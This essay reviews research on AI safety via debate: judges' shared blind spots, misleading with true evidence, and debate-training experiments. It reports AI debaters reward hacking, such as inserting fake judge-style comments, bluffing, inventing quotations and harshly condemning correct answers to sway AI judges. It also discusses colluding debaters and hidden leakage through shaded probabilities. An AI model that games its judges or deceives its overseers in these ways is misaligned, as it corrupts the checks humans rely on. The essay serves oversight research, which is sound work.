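Average accuracy is a poor guide to how judges will do against debaters trained to win. Suppose a judge gets 1% of small questions wrong. If the errors are random, asking again or asking someone else will usually correct them. But if the judge always gets the same questions wrong, a dishonest debater can learn which ones they are and split its argument so that the dispute ends on one of them. Errors on 1% of ordinary questions could then decide a large share of debates. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Researchers call this judge hacking when debaters learn to do it in training.

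In 2025 Irving, by then also at the institute, proposed a rule to make debate more robust to such errors. The rule assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob first commits to a test that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as ones people get wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that holds up under any set of errors within that limit.

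Irving pointed out that the rule is incomplete until someone specifies which set of questions the fraction covers. If the set is the questions people normally meet, trained debaters may end up on strange questions that are a tiny part of it and that people nearly always get wrong. Narrow subjects raise the opposite problem, because all the questions about one obscure theorem may make up less than ε of the total. Bob could then mark every one of them, and a truthful Alice could not win.

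Choosing ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested estimating it by paying for more careful human answers, or raising it until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little, though he was not enthusiastic about the second option.

Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a jury can be more or less accurate than a single juror, depending on how likely each juror is to be right. If 11 jurors each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each has a 40% chance. Jurors who are right on 60% of questions overall therefore offer little protection if debaters can find the questions on which most of them share the same mistake, because adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions.

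Juries also add little when their members tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges. Every three-model panel drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Carro and colleagues also found no significant gain from enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven.

The make-up of their panels mattered more. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the accuracy of panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In three-judge panels of copies, when only one judge had the right answer, that judge gave it up 25.8% of the time. When only one judge had the wrong answer, that judge corrected it 17.7% of the time. The judges on the mixed panels had different assigned personas as well as different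 models, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. None of the panels, human or AI, faced debaters who had learned to look for blind spots the judges shared.

### Misleading with true evidence

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it in many ways. If the debater also has a reason to make the judge blame poor maintenance, it can choose the evidence that suggests that cause. The liar in the MNIST experiment also had to use genuine pixels, but the honest player could win by correcting the false impression those pixels gave. In the bridge debate, the verdict is already right, so an opponent gains nothing by objecting.

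Holland and colleagues analyze mathematically how stated probabilities can reveal a hidden fact in the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice shifts each probability she states slightly up or down depending on the fact. Bob has to tolerate small discrepancies because honest estimates vary too. With shifts of size Δ over T steps, the information the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it has revealed the whole fact.

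Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is below 1/(2,400K), where K is the factor by which errors can grow. When K = 1, the leak that the proof guarantees therefore becomes large only after millions of steps. The proof also measures what a transcript reveals, not what a human reader would believe.

As a partial remedy, Bob may also object to a consistent drift over the last W steps. This exposes shifts about √W times smaller than checking any single step could, but the judge has to check more steps. It works against this particular way of shading numbers, but would not stop a debater from picking the most suggestive of several true facts about a bridge.

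### Questions of value

In all these experiments, the researchers could mark answers as right or wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had also asked for tests on moral questions. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then seeing whether a debate of two or three steps reduces the bias.

Irving said in the 2019 interview that such a test still needs some source of truth. His example came from an experiment that sent employers pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, which was white-sounding on one and black-sounding on the other. The résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more calls back. People may disagree about how good a résumé is and still be confident that the name should not matter. If a debater can win by using the name to make an applicant seem worse, debate has failed the test.

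He did not expect debate to settle all of ethics. Where people disagree too much or judge too unreliably, he wanted a debater to be able to win by arguing that the answer is not yet known. This requires that humanity can safely postpone such decisions, which he called a very strong assumption.

Irving also saw a difficulty in combining many people's values. If each person reflects at length before anyone votes, one person's reflection could lead to disaster. If people vote on each statement separately, the results may contradict each other. A majority can accept A, accept B and reject C, even though every voter agrees that A and B together imply C. Irving thought the solution was probably a mixture of the two approaches, but did not know what it would look like.

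Later experiments have tested controversial factual claims more than moral questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

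Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser, even on a subject they feel strongly about. But scientific articles had already settled the claims, so it tested biased judgement of facts rather than disagreement about values. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat contested values as a separate obstacle to human supervision.

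Carro and several of the same colleagues did use subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They recorded each model's own view, told it about a judge whose outlook conflicted with that view, and let it choose a side. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, but their arguments against those views got higher quality ratings. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

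Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not test whether debate leads judges to better moral conclusions. But the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, which is evidence against the hope that agents will argue for what they believe if they can choose their side.

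## Whether training produces honest debaters

The theory of debate describes what the best players would do, and most experiments on judges use debaters not trained to win. Developers who relied on debate would have to train the debaters, and in 2018 Irving and colleagues were unsure what the debaters would learn.

No real system will play optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal agents would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead the judge, though they admitted this was "far from a solid argument". They expected agents' honesty to depend heavily on whether judges value a better argument more than the exposure of a flaw. If judges mostly reward finding flaws, for example, agents may learn to allege flaws that do not exist.

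Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both agents have learned to be honest and to expose lies, they would get no more practice at exposing lies and could forget how. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can reduce this risk by making agents play against older versions of themselves. DeepMind did so for its first AlphaGo program but not for later versions, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge.

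### Training with and without a critic

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early success with self-play in 2024. They trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and this made the judge more accurate. But each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

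Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Their training repeated five steps:

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, playing Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
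2. The same model, playing Bob, reads her solution and writes a critique. He loses reward if he exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
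5. Training updates the model on both roles, while the judge never changes.

The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting comments written to look like the judge's or Bob's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

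With Bob as critic, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones much later in training, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the correct answers.

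The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The statistical comparison also treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The levelling off matters more in practice, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot stop training at that point.

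Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycling. The opponents came from points only 5% of training apart, so this comparison could miss a slow cycle, but the steady accuracy is some evidence against one.

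To test a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge then deteriorated faster. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weaker one it almost restored her accuracy to its earlier level. This supports the idea that a longer debate can compensate for a weaker judge, at least over this small range.

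In preliminary trials, two other variations did no better than training without a critic. One allowed draws, and the other used a critic that never learned. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

### What the critics learned

Bob did not become honest. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He behaved the same way when told to argue against her, so the reward had overridden his usual instructions.

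Some of his criticisms were useful, such as those pointing out steps Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and using capital letters for emphasis.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend this arrangement. They argue that developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so lies from Bob are acceptable if his attacks make her answers more accurate. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they regard his use of capital letters and his talk of catastrophic flaws as judge hacking.

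In the 2018 game neither agent had to argue for something false, but in the DeepMind experiment Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if that answer is right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can train a model to answer accurately, but it gives little reason to expect both debaters to be honest.

Another trial suggests that a debater who knows the truth may still fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. This is a problem for the 2018 paper's central claim, which requires that an agent able to spot a lie can also convince the judge of it.

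Without the word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a 150-word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but their judge was less reliable. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Accuracy can still improve under such a judge if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the proposer gains by being right.

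Several differences could explain the contrast:

- Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the other experiment could already solve and assess most of its easier problems, so the experimenters had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning. With less mathematics left to learn, persuasion may have been an easier way to gain reward.
- The critics who deceived the judge could write several hundred words, far more than Bob could.
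- One of the judges was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model. The deterioration was slower with a stronger judge.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that the judge matters. Wang trained small models on school mathematics against various judges, without a critic. Judges that were better at recognising right answers at the start were generally fooled less by the end. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 28% to 76%. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge faced the same model, the share rose from 16% to 47%. However, these judges accepted too many wrong answers, while the judge facing harsh critics rejected too many right ones, so the explanation may not apply to that judge.

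### Whether the critic needs to learn

Developers would not need self-play if a fixed critic worked as well as one that learns. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 using best-of-N selection, which imitates training by generating many responses and choosing the most successful ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. They could then select more strongly for solutions that survived criticism, for critiques that defeated solutions, or for both.

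On coding problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed this effect. Across the coding problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques made no significant further difference. A rebuttal helped on the coding problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where letting the model reason at greater length worked better than debate.

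This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a critic has to learn. Gould and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, since they used only 28 problems in their main tests and the results became noisier as they applied stronger selection. Best-of-N also picks from responses the model can already give, one problem at a time, so it cannot teach a trick that works on every problem. Such tricks may be common. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A critic may need to keep learning so it can expose new tricks as Alice discovers them.

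Training has not yet worked for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits up a claim and Bob assigns probabilities to the parts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the training on reading-comprehension questions with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round, which fits the theory's requirement that Bob respond to her current strategy. A stronger model judged the final subclaims.

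Neither agent clearly improved. In the main run with the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, while Alice's average reward was mostly negative and she still behaved almost like the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, her subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave them probabilities near 50% even though he could read the passage.

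Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that a lack of scale is not the whole explanation. Their evidence is too weak to establish this. The models were small and the debates shallow, and because Alice barely changed during training, the results don't show where successful training would lead. The experiment does show that sound incentives are of little use if the agents cannot yet produce sensible subclaims, because the rewards are then mostly noise.

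### Turn order

Self-play makes the debaters equally capable, but one of them may still benefit from speaking later. In the 2018 image game, the second player could use any winning strategy available to the first by ignoring the first player's previous move. Irving and colleagues proposed three remedies for such advantages:

- The agents could make their statements simultaneously. This treats them equally, but the game may be noisier and harder to learn.
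- They could hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read.
- The judge could give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points that the second player receives in Go. This is easiest if the judge gives graded scores.

Later experiments confirm that order matters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of Bob's advantage to seeing Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make. In the longer debates of Wells and colleagues, the critic also spoke last. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then to attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, which would prevent this.

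Giving Alice the last word helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, but she used it partly to accuse Bob in capital letters. That judge also had an extra argument to read, so the result does not isolate the effect of speaking last. A handicap would be simple to add to this design because the average of eight votes is already a graded score. But researchers would have to choose it carefully, because Bob's advantage also forces Alice to write solutions that withstand criticism.

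### Access to the opponent's thoughts

Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each agent read the other's activations, the internal values that a neural network computes as it works. An agent that knows a statement is false may represent that fact internally even if it doesn't say so. They argued that sharing activations would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Refuting a lie would still require persuading a judge who cannot read the activations.

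Training should treat the shared activations as fixed information, because otherwise Alice could learn to adjust her activations to manipulate Bob. Sharing activations also would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where Alice herself does not know which step is false.

In the DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob shared the model's weights, but neither could see the other's written reasoning. They had the same abilities, but Bob did not know what Alice was thinking about a particular problem. This could matter because an opponent who could read her reasoning would not have to wait for her to reveal that she meant to give a wrong answer. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she sometimes did reveal it, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

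Training eventually overcame those instructions, and Alice's peak accuracy was similar to that of a model without them. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model following a prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

### The cost of debating

A model that must learn to debate may have less capacity left for the task itself. Irving and colleagues hoped the loss would be small because looking for objections to one's own arguments is a good way to think. They also noted that ordinary training often needs auxiliary networks that developers later discard, as they would the critic.

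Debate trained more slowly in the DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Because one model played both roles, learning one role may have interfered with learning the other. Two separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

Debate also fell 2.6 percentage points short of training on the correct answers, so developers who have such answers would have little reason to use it. It is more competitive on tasks without an answer key, where the alternative is an AI judge with no critic to help it. Debate was designed for those tasks, but mathematics is not one of them, and persuasive nonsense may be harder to recognise in an open-ended research plan than in a calculation.

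Training also takes human time. The 2018 plan was to let a model judge most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further, and expect people to design the rules and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. They argue that people can't supply verdicts fast enough when a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Leaving the judging to a model makes debate practical, but people could miss the judge's errors unless their audits are good.

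### Training AI to persuade

Irving and colleagues conceded that training a powerful AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but found that this made the problem worse, because nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly, and agents that no longer had to compete could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also argued that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach agents to fool their reward functions, so the danger is not specific to debate.

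The DeepMind results support that reply, because Alice learned to impersonate the judge when she had no opponent. But they also support the worry, because Bob learned to bluff. Discarding Bob's critiques after training does not remove what he learned, since developers keep the same model that played him. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

Short statements may limit the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over expert human persuaders largely to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The conversations had no opposing debater, but the result fits the finding that Bob dominated when he could write as much as he liked.

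An opponent also protects the judge only if it is trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that are not misaligned enough to do this, and preventing the tendency from developing.

Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to align much more capable systems. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist at Resolution, debated the supervision of such systems with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected the problem to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement.
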